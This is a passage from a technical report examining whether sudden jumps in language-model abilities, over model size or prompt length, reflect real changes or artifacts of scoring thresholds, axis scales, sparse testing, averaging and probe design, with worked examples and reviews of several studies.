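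Schaeffer et al. also produced jumps on purpose, in small image-processing networks whose error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a cutoff, or gave credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. A scoring rule is therefore enough to create a jump. This does not show that scoring created any particular published jump, and they state explicitly that language models may still have real emergent abilities.

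### The same arithmetic as a prompt grows

Every prompt in the GPT-3 experiment contained two worked examples, so applying this argument to context length is an inference. The step from probability to score still applies. Suppose that adding examples to a prompt raises the probability of each token in a ten-token answer from 0.5 to 0.7, then 0.9, then 0.99. The exact-match rate then rises from about 0.001 to 0.03, then 0.35, then 0.90.

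If a model answers correctly at a rate of 0.001, a test of 100 prompts will produce no correct answers about nine times in ten. It would take about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. A researcher who can read the model's probabilities can find the rate with less computation by adding up the log-probabilities of the correct answer's tokens. The sum is the logarithm of the exact-match rate for sampled output, however small that rate is.

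If each token's log-odds rise steadily, its probability already follows an S-shaped curve, and exact match makes that curve only somewhat steeper. If all ten tokens of an answer follow the earlier invented model, which starts at log-odds of −10 and gains 0.5 with each example, exact match mainly delays the rise. The exact-match rate reaches 50% at about 25 examples, against 20 for a single token, and climbs from 10% to 90% in a little over six examples instead of nine. Longer answers delay the rise further, but the climb always takes at least about 70% as many examples as it does for a single token.

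Real answers mix easy tokens with hard ones. If nine tokens are nearly certain and the tenth has a probability of 2%, the exact-match rate is about 2% as well, and from then on it follows the tenth token. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses this idea to build a continuous counterpart to exact match, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. (Results from repeated training runs still fell into separate clusters under that measure.)

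Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not independent. This matters less for exact match than it seems, because the probability of sampling a given answer is exactly the product of its tokens' probabilities, provided that each is computed with the correct earlier tokens in place. However, using one average p for many questions can give the wrong exact-match rate. If p is 1 for half of the questions and 0.8 for the rest, the average is 0.9. Using that average gives an exact-match rate of 35% for ten-token answers, but the actual rate is 55%.

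### Top-choice scoring and the spread of crossover points

Multiple-choice accuracy can jump regardless of answer length. On a single question with two options, the score is 0 while the correct option is less probable than the other and 1 once it is more probable, so the score jumps no matter how slowly the probabilities change.

A benchmark averages many such steps, so its accuracy at N examples is the share of questions whose crossover point lies below N. *From Approximation to Emergence* writes the general form as

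A = P(Z > τ)

where Z is an underlying score that varies and τ is the threshold. Suppose that every question gains 0.5 in log-odds per example, and that the starting values are normally distributed around −10 with a standard deviation of 2. Accuracy then takes about ten examples to climb from 10% to 90%. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it takes about one. The probabilities change at the same pace in both tests, so the steepness of average accuracy reflects how similar the questions are. A set of questions written from one template could produce a very sharp curve for this reason alone.

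With more than two options, the rivals matter too. An option with a probability of 30% wins if three others share the rest equally, and one with 45% loses to a single rival with 50%. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how this weakens the link between training and test scores. They used five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, and began with the log-probability of the correct answer among all possible tokens. On one science benchmark, this had a correlation above 0.75 with the amount of training computation for about 90% of the questions. They then rescaled the probabilities so that those of the available options added up to one:

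p(correct among options) = p(correct) / Σ p(each option)

After this step, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Picking the top option lowered the correlations further, and using the Brier score, which is calculated from the probabilities themselves, did not restore them. Predicting accuracy requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one.

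The same thing can happen within a prompt. Suppose nothing in the prompt indicates that the answer should be a letter, and a model gives A, B, C and D a combined probability of 1%, equally divided. After a few examples in the right format, the combined probability rises to 99%, still equally divided. The probability of the correct letter has risen 99-fold, from 0.25% to nearly 25%, but the model is still guessing. A graph of the correct letter's log-probability would show a large rise, even though accuracy hasn't improved.

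### Thresholds in the scorer and in the decoder

If a researcher reads a model's probabilities and records only the top option, the threshold is part of the analysis, and a different scoring rule would change the graph but not the model's behavior. The decoder, the software that turns probabilities into text, can also contain a threshold. Greedy decoding, for example, always picks the most probable token. That threshold is part of the system people use, so rescoring the text cannot remove it.

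This slightly complicates the GPT-3 result. Schaeffer and colleagues collected outputs at temperature 1, where the model samples from its unmodified probabilities, and at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding). Greedy decoding applies a threshold to each token before anyone counts edits, so the edit distance for one question moves in steps, and a smooth curve requires averaging over many questions.

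A small change in probability can alter a whole reply if it changes the first word. For example, a customer-service model might decide whether to grant a refund and begin its reply with "Yes" or "No". If one more example in its prompt raises the log-odds of "Yes" from −0.1 to 0.1, the probability of "Yes" rises from 47.5% to 52.5%, and under greedy decoding the first word changes from "No" to "Yes". The model computes every later token with that word in its context, so the explanation, the tone and the next steps probably change too.

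There is good evidence that a model's own output can steer it in this way, although the evidence comes from long tasks with many steps, not from single answers. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when their earlier errors are still in the context. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in view. Telling models to check their own work did not completely fix the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes the same work, by Sinha and colleagues. In Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the effect did not depend on size, and it went away when the models reasoned before answering.

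If errors lead to further errors, edit distance is no longer linear. In the extreme case, one wrong token makes all the later ones wrong. For a ten-token answer and the four probabilities used above, the expected number of wrong tokens is then 9.0, 7.7, 4.1 and 0.5, instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0.1. Exact match is unaffected, because the first error already reduces the score to zero.

### Six measures of the same change

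The next table applies six measures to the invented model with a ten-token answer. It assumes that the model samples each token from two alternatives and that an error in one token doesn't cause errors in later ones. The Brier score is the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the outcome. For two alternatives it simplifies to (1 − p)², and lower is better.

| Measure | 10 examples | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
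|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds per token | −5 | −2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Log-probability per token | −5.01 | −2.58 | −0.69 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Brier score per token | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Edit distance | 9.9 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Exact-match rate | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Top choice correct | no | no | tie | yes | yes |

Only the log-odds move in equal steps, which the example assumes. The Brier score is continuous, but its curve is steeper than the probability curve here, covering the middle 80% of its range in about seven examples rather than nine. Log-probability rises in nearly a straight line up to the crossover and then flattens, and someone could mistake the flattening for the point where the model stopped learning.

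| Measure | What it hides | Where it is nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (top choice) | Any change that leaves the top option the same | Jumps at each question's crossover |
| Exact match | Partly correct answers, and very low success rates in small tests | Near zero until almost every token is reliable |
| Edit distance | How serious an error is | Curved if errors cause further errors, stepped under greedy decoding |
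| Brier score | Whether the correct option gained or the wrong ones just became more even | Quadratic in probability, and flat near a perfect score |
| Log-probability | Whether rival answers gained just as much | Levels off as the probability nears 1 |
| Log-odds | Whether either alternative is at all likely | Magnifies small changes in probability near 0 and 1 |

A metric described as "continuous" can still have a threshold. Berti and colleagues cite tasks on which partial-credit metrics still jumped with model size, including a translation task scored with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that an output shares with a reference translation. But Schaeffer and colleagues show in their appendix that BLEU has a threshold. It multiplies the match rates for sequences of one to four words, so a perfect three-word output, which contains no four-word sequence, scores zero.

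### Thresholds that persist under continuous measures

Some replies to Schaeffer and colleagues use better measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their scores on twelve tasks with their pre-training loss, the average error on training text. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were English and Chinese exam questions and math problems, models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all performed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. For the exam questions, the threshold remained when the researchers plotted the probability of the correct option and the Brier score.

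Du and colleagues explain why a falling Brier score can mislead. On a four-option test, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, though neither has learned anything about the questions. Only scores below 0.75 beat guessing, and on the exam questions models reached those only after the threshold. This matters for the 2023 paper, in which jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that the published scores were divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest model beat guessing on the four tasks shown, and the smooth improvement among the smaller ones was not a gain in skill.

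Performance in their data climbs gradually beyond the threshold, so in this report's terms the threshold may be a break in slope but not a jump. It also can't be applied directly to context length, because a model's pre-training loss doesn't change with the length of the prompt. The point about baselines does apply. If a model's Brier score improves over the first few examples, the model may only have learned to spread its probability more evenly across the answers, so one should compare the score with that of uniform guessing before calling the change progress.

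Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on web text mixed with invented biographies. They then tested the models' recall of facts such as birthplaces, using greedy decoding and exact match. This is just the kind of scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues distrust. For a model with 70 million parameters, average accuracy over three runs depended on the biographies' share of the training data as follows:

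| Share of biographies | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% or less of its training data, but recalled 80% when they made up 40%. Gu and colleagues also found the transition in the validation loss, which doesn't depend on decoding or exact match. They attribute it to limited capacity. A model that can't store everything minimizes its total loss by storing whatever reduces that loss most, which includes the biographies only when they are common enough or the model is large enough. Below the threshold, more training barely helped, even when the smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times.

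This is strong evidence that not every jump comes from the scoring. However, the mechanism operates during training. The weights are fixed while a prompt grows, so the model doesn't reallocate its storage with each new example. The method of checking whether a transition in exact match also appears in the loss still applies. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) extends this method by looking for breaks that occur at the same point of training in several continuous measures. The same could be done over context length, although measures computed from the same output are not independent evidence.

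### Whether any performance curve can settle it

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that no curve of external behavior, smooth or abrupt, can show that a trained network has entered a new internal phase. Their criterion for emergence is a simpler description of the network's internal workings, which doesn't require a sudden change. They give the example of a computer program that works only once someone adds its last control loop. The program's performance jumps at that point, but the jump doesn't make its ability emergent.

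They are writing about scale and training, but their central point applies equally to prompts. The temperature-conversion example near the start of this report had a smooth error curve even though the method changed completely. Another of their objections is weaker for context length. They note that a single quantity, such as temperature, usually drives a phase transition in physics, whereas "scale" combines huge amounts of interdependent text and parameters. The number of coin flips in a prompt is much closer to a single quantity, at least when every flip carries the same kind of evidence.

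Curves can still help us decide whether to look for a reorganization inside the model. If a jump in accuracy becomes a straight line in log-odds, the jump gives no reason to suspect a reorganization, though one may have happened. If the log-odds also jump, a reorganization is worth looking for.

### Users who need the whole answer

Jason Wei defends the earlier reports on more practical grounds. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, he argues that for a task like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is partly about what a metric means for mastery of the task, not just about its mathematical form. A payment to an account number with one wrong digit doesn't arrive, and a program with one wrong token may not run. Exact match is the natural measure for these uses,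 and an ability that goes from 3% to 90% accuracy has become usable in a way it wasn't before.

This reply applies equally to context length. Someone deciding how many examples to put in a prompt should look at the rate of usable answers, measured with the decoder they plan to use. But if the curve is steep as a measure of usefulness, that is compatible with every step of the argument about probabilities.

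In the same article, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, raises a different objection. She still considers the abilities unpredictable because the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will jump, or when. For context length, part of that prediction is easy, since a researcher who has the token probabilities at a given number of examples can multiply them to get the exact-match rate for sampled answers. Forecasting those probabilities for a longer prompt is much harder, as the previous section suggests, because very different learning laws can fit similarly well.

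## How plotting and averaging create jumps and hide them

A score that involves no threshold can still appear to jump on a graph. Suppose a model's score rises by 0.001 with every example in its prompt. It gains 0.009 between 1 and 10 examples, 0.09 between 10 and 100, and 0.9 between 100 and 1,000. Researchers often plot context length on a logarithmic axis, which gives each of these ranges the same width. The score then looks almost flat for two thirds of the graph and rises steeply in the last third, even though every example adds the same amount.

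### The horizontal axis

On a logarithmic axis, the slope at N examples is N times the gain per example. If S is the score, then

dS/d(ln N) = N × dS/dN

A gain of 0.001 per example therefore looks a hundred times steeper at 1,000 examples than at 10. A climb of fixed width also looks sharper the later it comes. The invented model from earlier climbs from 10% to 90% over about nine examples, centered on the twentieth. That climb takes up 6.5% of a logarithmic axis that runs from 1 to 1,000. If it were centered on the 200th example instead, it would take up 0.6% and look like a vertical line. On a linear axis with the same range, both climbs take up 0.9%.

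Linear and logarithmic axes for N are both reasonable, because the log-odds may grow in proportion to N or to its logarithm, and both patterns fit the released models about equally well. It therefore makes sense to plot the data both ways and to distrust a takeoff that appears on only one of the graphs.

### Tests at a few lengths

Tests with long documents often double the length each time. Suppose that a model's score starts at 90% and falls by half a percentage point with every thousand tokens:

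| Tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 88% | 86% | 82% | 74% | 58% | 26% |
| Drop since the previous test | | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

If a graph spaces these lengths evenly, the score seems to drop suddenly after 64,000 tokens, although testing every 4,000 tokens would show a drop of only two points each time. A wide gap between tests can also hide a real sudden drop. If the score had stayed at 58% up to 90,000 tokens and then dropped at once to 26%, the last two results would be the same as they are here.

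*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and 11 of them also at 200,000. From 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B lost 28.3 points, which the study calls a "collapse", but a steady loss of about 0.3 points per thousand tokens would produce the same two scores. The study also picked each model's best temperature and hardware separately at each length, so a model's two scores may come from different settings.

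Longer inputs can clearly hurt performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports losses of 13.9% to 85% in five models as inputs grew, even though the inputs stayed well within the lengths the models are supposed to handle. Performance fell by a similar amount even when the relevant evidence came immediately before the question. But a large loss between a short input and a long one doesn't show whether performance fell suddenly or gradually.

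### A reported collapse at a critical length

Wang, Min and Zou (2026), in *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs*, claim that performance drops suddenly as context grows. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with a maximum context length of 131,072 tokens, on 1,000 reading-comprehension questions and scored its answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. F1 stayed at around 0.56 up to 40% of the maximum length, then fell to 0.302 by 50%, a span of about 13,000 tokens. They put the critical threshold at 43.2%.

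The paper avoided widely spaced tests by using every text at its natural length, instead of cutting or padding it to a few fixed lengths. It argues that this gives cleaner evidence that length is the cause. But the texts and questions then change along with the length. All the short items came from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about brief passages, and all the long ones came from NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about long stories. (The paper gives the length of the SQuAD items as 5% to 10% of the maximum in one place and less than 1% in another.) The NarrativeQA items averaged 68% of the maximum length, with a standard deviation of 19 points, so probably only a few dozen were shorter than 40%. The high average score below the threshold therefore mostly reflects results on SQuAD.

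The supposed cliff lies within the range of the NarrativeQA items, so the change of dataset can't fully explain it. However, it may depend on few questions, since Wang and colleagues guarantee only 20 items in each tenth of the range. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, which is plausible for scores from 0 to 1, an average over 20 items has a standard error of about 0.09, compared with the claimed drop of 0.25.

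Wang and colleagues also removed every item with a score of exactly 0 or 1 before they looked for a threshold. An answer scored 1 if it contained the reference answer word for word, whatever else it said. If longer texts turned completely right answers into completely wrong ones, the remaining data would not show it. The threshold therefore describes only answers that partly overlapped with the reference.

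The paper then applies five detection methods, which place the threshold between 41.8% and 45.0% of the maximum length. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because four of the methods searched only between 30% and 60%, and the fifth only between 35% and 55%, so none could have found a threshold at 20% or 80%. Four of the five also share the same filtering steps, as the paper acknowledges.

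The paper's averages don't support a sudden drop over a steady decline. Mean F1 between 40% and 50% of the maximum length was 0.429, halfway between 0.556 and 0.302. A steady decline would give that figure if the items were evenly spread. A sudden drop at 43.2% would give about 0.38, though one at 45% would also give 0.429. The paper defines abruptness as a drop of more than 30% over one increment of length, but doesn't fix the size of the increment. The steady decline in the table above meets this definition when the length doubles from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, because the score falls by 55%, but not when the score is measured every 4,000 tokens, because it never falls by more than about 7% in a step.

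Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical prediction, based on how the model encodes each token's position. Their formula multiplies a period of 62,832 tokens by 0.4 to 0.5, which gives roughly 19% to 24% of the maximum length. The 49% they report as a close match is the full period, not multiplied by anything. So the theory doesn't support the threshold either. Qwen2.5-7B may well do worse on very long stories, but this experiment does not establish that it fails at a critical length.

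### Curves with up to 2,000 examples

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025) found much smoother curves in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*. They filled prompts with labeled examples for five classification tasks, such as matching a bank customer's message to one of 77 kinds of request. They tested three versions of Llama-2-7B, along with Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts contained one to about 2,000 examples, and they averaged each result over ten random orderings of the training data and 250 test questions. They also restricted the models to valid labels, so a model couldn't gain accuracy just by learning what the labels were.

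Accuracy rose with the number of examples on nearly every task and then flattened. It never fell significantly at higher numbers, and the study reports no jump. In the Llama version with the longest context, going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points across the five tasks. If that gain were spread evenly over a logarithmic axis, accuracy would rise by about 5.5 points from 10 to 20 examples and again from 500 to 1,000. On a linear axis, the earlier rise would look fifty times steeper, and a reader might conclude that the model had learned nearly everything at the start.

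Bertsch and colleagues also report when each model "saturated", meaning the smallest tested number of examples at which it reached 95% of its best accuracy. For the same version of Llama, this was 75 examples on a task with six labels and 1,000 on a task with 151. These figures can only be numbers that the researchers tested. On the bank task the figure is 750, so the model reached 95% of its best accuracy with more than 500 examples but no more than 750.

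These results don't refute the claim about a critical length, even though both studies used Qwen2.5-7B. The longest prompts in Bertsch and colleagues' study were roughly 41,000 to 48,000 tokens, below the length of about 52,000 at which Wang and colleagues place the start of the collapse. The studies also added different kinds of text, since another labeled example is useful while another chapter of a novel may be irrelevant to the question. Bertsch and colleagues also left out some tasks on which other researchers had found that long prompts didn't reliably help. They note that on those tasks, models scored close to zero with short prompts or got worse as the first few examples were added.

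An average can also change smoothly while results on individual questions change suddenly. In one experiment, Bertsch and colleagues let each example attend only to nearby examples, while the test question could attend to all of them. On the bank task, blocks of 50 examples were enough to recover 95% of normal performance. They infer that the models mostly look up relevant examples instead of combining all the examples into a general rule.

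If that is right, the answer to a question might change as soon as one relevant example appears. In the extreme case, a model always gets a question wrong until the prompt includes an example with the right label, and always gets it right afterwards. With 77 equally common labels, average accuracy would rise smoothly, from 12% after 10 random examples to 48% after 50, 73% after 100 and 96% after 250, even though each question switches from wrong to right in a single step.

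### How sudden switches average into a smooth curve

The same can happen with probabilities. Suppose a researcher writes ten prompts and adds examples to each. In every prompt, a single example raises the probability of some behavior from 0% to 100%. This happens at example 15 in one prompt and at examples 17, 18, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 and 27 in the others. The next table compares the average probability across these prompts with the average for ten copies of the invented model that gains 0.5 in log-odds with every example.

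| Examples | Average of ten sudden switches | Ten gradual curves |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0% | 5% |
| 16 | 10% | 12% |
| 18 | 30% | 27% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 22 | 70% | 73% |
| 24 | 90% | 88% |
| 26 | 90% | 95% |
| 28 | 100% | 98% |

The averages are never more than about five points apart, and with a few hundred prompts they could be almost identical. But at 20 examples, five of the individual prompts in the first case are at 0% and five are at 100%, while in the second case all ten are at 50%.

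Psychologists have long known about this problem because they used to average the learning curves of groups of animals or people. *Slow or sudden*, a review for neuroscientists, traces the warnings back to the 1930s, when Krechevsky insisted on studying each animal individually. In 1956, William Estes warned that infinitely many sets of individual curves could produce the same average. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* applies his warning to people who have to discover a rule for sorting objects. Each person may discover the rule suddenly, but at a different time, so the group seems to learn gradually. The problem persists, and *Revisiting Hebb* makes the same point about experiments in which people's memory for a repeated list appears to improve a little with each repetition.

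In 2004, C. R. Gallistel and colleagues fitted curves to individual animals' data from several kinds of experiment and concluded that behavior usually changed abruptly. Harris, a psychologist, then used this method on rats learning when to approach a food tray. Their responses often began late but then increased fairly gradually. A formula in which learning grew steadily but became visible only above a threshold fitted each rat's data as well as the type of curve Gallistel's group had proposed did. So individual curves don't always show sudden learning, and a late start can come from gradual growth and a threshold.

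Averaging also distorts gradual curves. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* illustrates this with five people whose error rates rise equally fast as problems get harder, but from different starting points, so the average rises more slowly than any of the five. If the invented model's crossover points vary between prompts with a standard deviation of eight examples, the average takes about 22 examples to climb from 10% to 90%, compared with nine for a single prompt. A researcher who fitted a curve to that average would conclude that each example adds about 0.2 to the log-odds, when it adds 0.5. Bigelow and colleagues could have underestimated the strength of evidence for the same reason, since they estimated it from averages over a hundred prompts.

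Averaging over prompts can hide jumps but can't create them. The slope of an average is the average of the individual slopes, so it can't be steeper than the steepest individual curve. If the average jumps between two neighboring context lengths, at least some of the prompts must jump there too, provided that the prompts are the same at both lengths and sampling noise is small. A gradual average is much weaker evidence, because individual prompts could be changing either gradually or suddenly.

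### Two clusters of training runs

Researchers who study model size usually have the opposite problem, because they train only one network at each size and have nothing to average. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, by Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues, examines what a single run misses. At each size, the team trained 250 small networks on a counting task and 200 on an addition task. Within each group, the networks differed only in the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. The team then tested the networks on longer problems than those used in training. The counting networks, for example, trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to continue to 60.

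At many sizes, the results were bimodal, meaning they fell into two clusters. Some networks handled the longer problems well, while others with the same size and training data mostly failed. The researchers could pick one seed whose accuracy jumped at a certain size and another whose accuracy rose almost in a straight line. Sharing a seed gives networks of different sizes nothing meaningful in common, so each of these curves is a series of independent draws.

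To see how a gradual change in the odds of success can look like a jump, suppose that failed runs score 5% and successful runs score 90%:

| Share of runs that succeed | 30% | 45% | 55% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 30.5% | 43.3% | 51.8% | 64.5% |
| Most common accuracy | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |

The most common result jumps from 5% to 90% when the share of successes passes one half, but the share itself doesn't jump there. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in the addition task, where the most common accuracy rose sharply at one size. The mean changed more gradually, as did the share of runs with at least 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs.

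The one real break came between two and three layers, where the addition results changed abruptly from a single cluster of failures to two separate clusters. In the counting task, no single-layer network could handle the longer sequences, however wide it was. Zhao and colleagues conclude that each task requires a minimum capacity, but that this minimum can be well below the size at which most runs succeed. A researcher with only one run per size would probably overestimate it.

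They also checked whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters. For this they used the continuous counterpart described earlier, the highest loss on any single token, averaged over all test sequences X:

error = (1/|X|) Σₓ maxᵢ L(xᵢ)

Here L(xᵢ) is the loss on token i, given the correct tokens before it. This measure can't jump unless the loss on some token does. The clusters were still there, though in the counting task the failures were more spread out than under exact match.

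Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers instead took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training. The training text mixed news articles with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture (although the appendix gives 20 for some runs of the larger model).

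With 5% exam questions, most of the smaller models scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score for random guessing among four options. With more than 20%, all of them scored around the guessing level or higher. The larger model already did so consistently at 10%.

For the 10% mixture, the researchers applied Hartigan's dip test to the negative log-probability of the correct answers. The test finds the single-peaked distribution that best fits the data and measures the largest gap between the two. Data with a single peak would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times (p < 0.001). This rules out one peak but doesn't establish that there are exactly two. The negative log-probability also separated some weak models that accuracy had grouped together near zero. Over the same 80 seeds, the ordinary training loss had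 a single, smooth peak, so the clusters seem to be specific to the exam task.

These results count against both sides of the debate over emergent abilities. Separate clusters remained under continuous measures, although Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that such measures would usually remove a jump. Models of the same size either had the ability or lacked it, and the probability of having it changed gradually with size. This conflicts with the view, common among those who believe in emergence, that an ability appears at a certain size. A jump from one model to the next can therefore be a real difference between those two models without being a threshold in size.

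The language-model result is less dramatic than it may sound, because the gap between the clusters is mostly between models that used the answer format and models that didn't. A score near zero means that a model didn't produce valid answers, and guessing would score 25%. Replacing the last layers of a trained model also differs from training a new one.

### From training runs to prompts

To adapt this experiment to context length, researchers would compare many prompts of the same length in one model. Results would then vary with which examples the prompts contain and their order, rather than with differences in weights between training runs. Results that are bimodal across training runs need not be bimodal across prompts, so researchers have to measure the variation across prompts directly.

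Bertsch and colleagues found that the order of examples in a prompt matters less as the context grows, at least on the tasks they tested. When they shuffled the examples, the share of predictions that changed was less than half as large with 1,000 examples as with 10. But when they grouped examples with the same label together in prompts of 1,169 examples, accuracy on the 151-label task fell by 25.7 points in one version of Llama.

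Prompts also have an advantage over training runs, because a researcher can extend a prompt by one example and keep everything before it. Neighboring points on the curve then share nearly all of their context. Bertsch and colleagues did this by taking the first n examples from each random ordering. Writing a new prompt for every length repeats the problem with random seeds. If prompts fall into two clusters, the curve may jump back and forth between them even though no single prompt would switch clusters as it grows.

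A suitable measure of spread is the variance across prompts divided by the largest variance possible. If the average probability is p, the variance can't exceed p(1 − p), and it reaches that value only when every prompt is at 0% or 100%. In the example with ten prompts, the ratio at 20 examples is 1 for the sudden switches and 0 for the gradual curves. Still, a high ratio at one length doesn't prove that any prompt switched suddenly. If each prompt takes nine examples to change but the crossover points range from 20 to 200, most prompts will be near 0% or 100% at any given length. To rule out gradual changes like these, researchers have to track each prompt separately as they add one example at a time.

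The choice of measure can also create clusters. If a researcher records one sampled answer per prompt, each result is "yes" or "no", even if the probability of "yes" is 50% for every prompt. Recording probabilities avoids that problem, but they can still form two groups when the underlying evidence does not. Suppose the log-odds across prompts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. About 46% of the prompts have a probability below 10% or above 90%, and only about 11% have one between 40% and 60%. A histogram of the probabilities therefore has two peaks, although a histogram of the log-odds has one. With a mean of 0, the probabilities have two peaks whenever the standard deviation of the log-odds exceeds about 1.4.

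Two clusters in the log-odds would be more interesting, but they might reflect two kinds of prompt. For instance, half the prompts may include an example that closely resembles the test question. A researcher can check this by removing that example, or by adding a similar one to the prompts that lack it. If the clusters then merge, they came from a difference in the evidence the prompts contained.

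## Measuring change inside the model: probes, principal components and graph energy

Researchers can also look for changes in a model's activations, without scoring any answers. But Llama-3.1-8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers at every layer, so researchers use probes, principal components or graph energies to reduce them to one or two that can be plotted. Like answer scores, each of these measures can make a gradual change look sudden or a sudden one look gradual.

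### A probe's score, probability and label

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's representations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the representation h by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

In logistic regression, the usual method, the sigmoid function turns this score into a probability. The label is "yes" if the probability is above 50%. Suppose that a representation moves in a straight line at a constant speed as the context grows, so that the score rises by 1 every 100 tokens:

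| Tokens | 0 | 200 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −5 | −3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Probability | 0.7% | 4.7% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 95% | 99.3% |
| Label | no | no | no | tie | yes | yes | yes |

Equal steps in the score produce very unequal steps in the probability, as steady evidence did in the coin example. The label changes only once, at token 500.

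The steepness of the probability curve also depends on how the researcher trained the probe. Multiplying w and b by four changes none of the labels, but the probability then climbs from 10% to 90% in about 110 tokens instead of 440. If a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, scaling up the weights always improves the fit, so training keeps increasing them unless a penalty on large weights stops it. With a weak penalty, the probability can look like a step even though the representation moves steadily. Dividing the score by the length of w avoids this, because it gives the representation's distance from the boundary.

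### A probe away from its training data

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on short prompts, where true statements score 3 and false ones −3, and then applies it to long prompts. In the long prompts, all the activations drift in a direction unrelated to truth that happens to raise every score by 4. True statements now score 7 and false ones 1, so the probe labels them all true. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, although the gap between the two groups is still 6.

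In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested probes for "factuality", mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They paired each yes/no question with both answers and trained a probe to tell from the model's representation of an answer whether it was correct. The training questions covered generic topics such as basic science. Some followed an instruction to give opposite answers because it was "opposite day", so that the probe could not simply learn which answer the model was about to give.

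They then replayed conversations to the model and applied the probe after each turn. They summarized the result as a margin, where φ is the probe's raw score and a⁺ and a⁻ are the correct and incorrect answers to question q:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

The margin stayed roughly stable for generic questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, so the probe now rated the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones. This happened in a conversation about whether the model was conscious, and in another about chakras in which the model ended up describing itself as a god. The accuracy of the model's own answers also fell, from 86.4% with no conversation to 36.4% on questions about consciousness, and from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras.

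In this reversal, the answers changed places along the probe's direction. A general drift in the activations can't explain it, because the margin subtracts one answer's score from the other's, which cancels b and any shift that affects both answers equally. If factuality had merely moved to an unrelated direction, the margin would have fallen to about zero. The sigmoid didn't exaggerate the change either, since the margin uses raw scores.

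What the direction represents is less clear. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and one denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. They think the representations follow the role the model is playing, not a lasting belief. They tested only a few conversations and acknowledge that asking the question may itself affect the representation. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion one, so results from small models may not carry over to larger ones.

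These reversals don't show a discontinuity, because each measurement comes after a whole turn (a user's message and a reply), and each turn can bring in a new kind of information, as "Answer in French" did in the earlier example. The reversals do mean that a fixed probe can fail partway through a single context. Training a new probe at each length would restore accuracy but might hide the change in direction, so it makes sense to use both fixed and retrained probes.

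### Random walks over a grid of words

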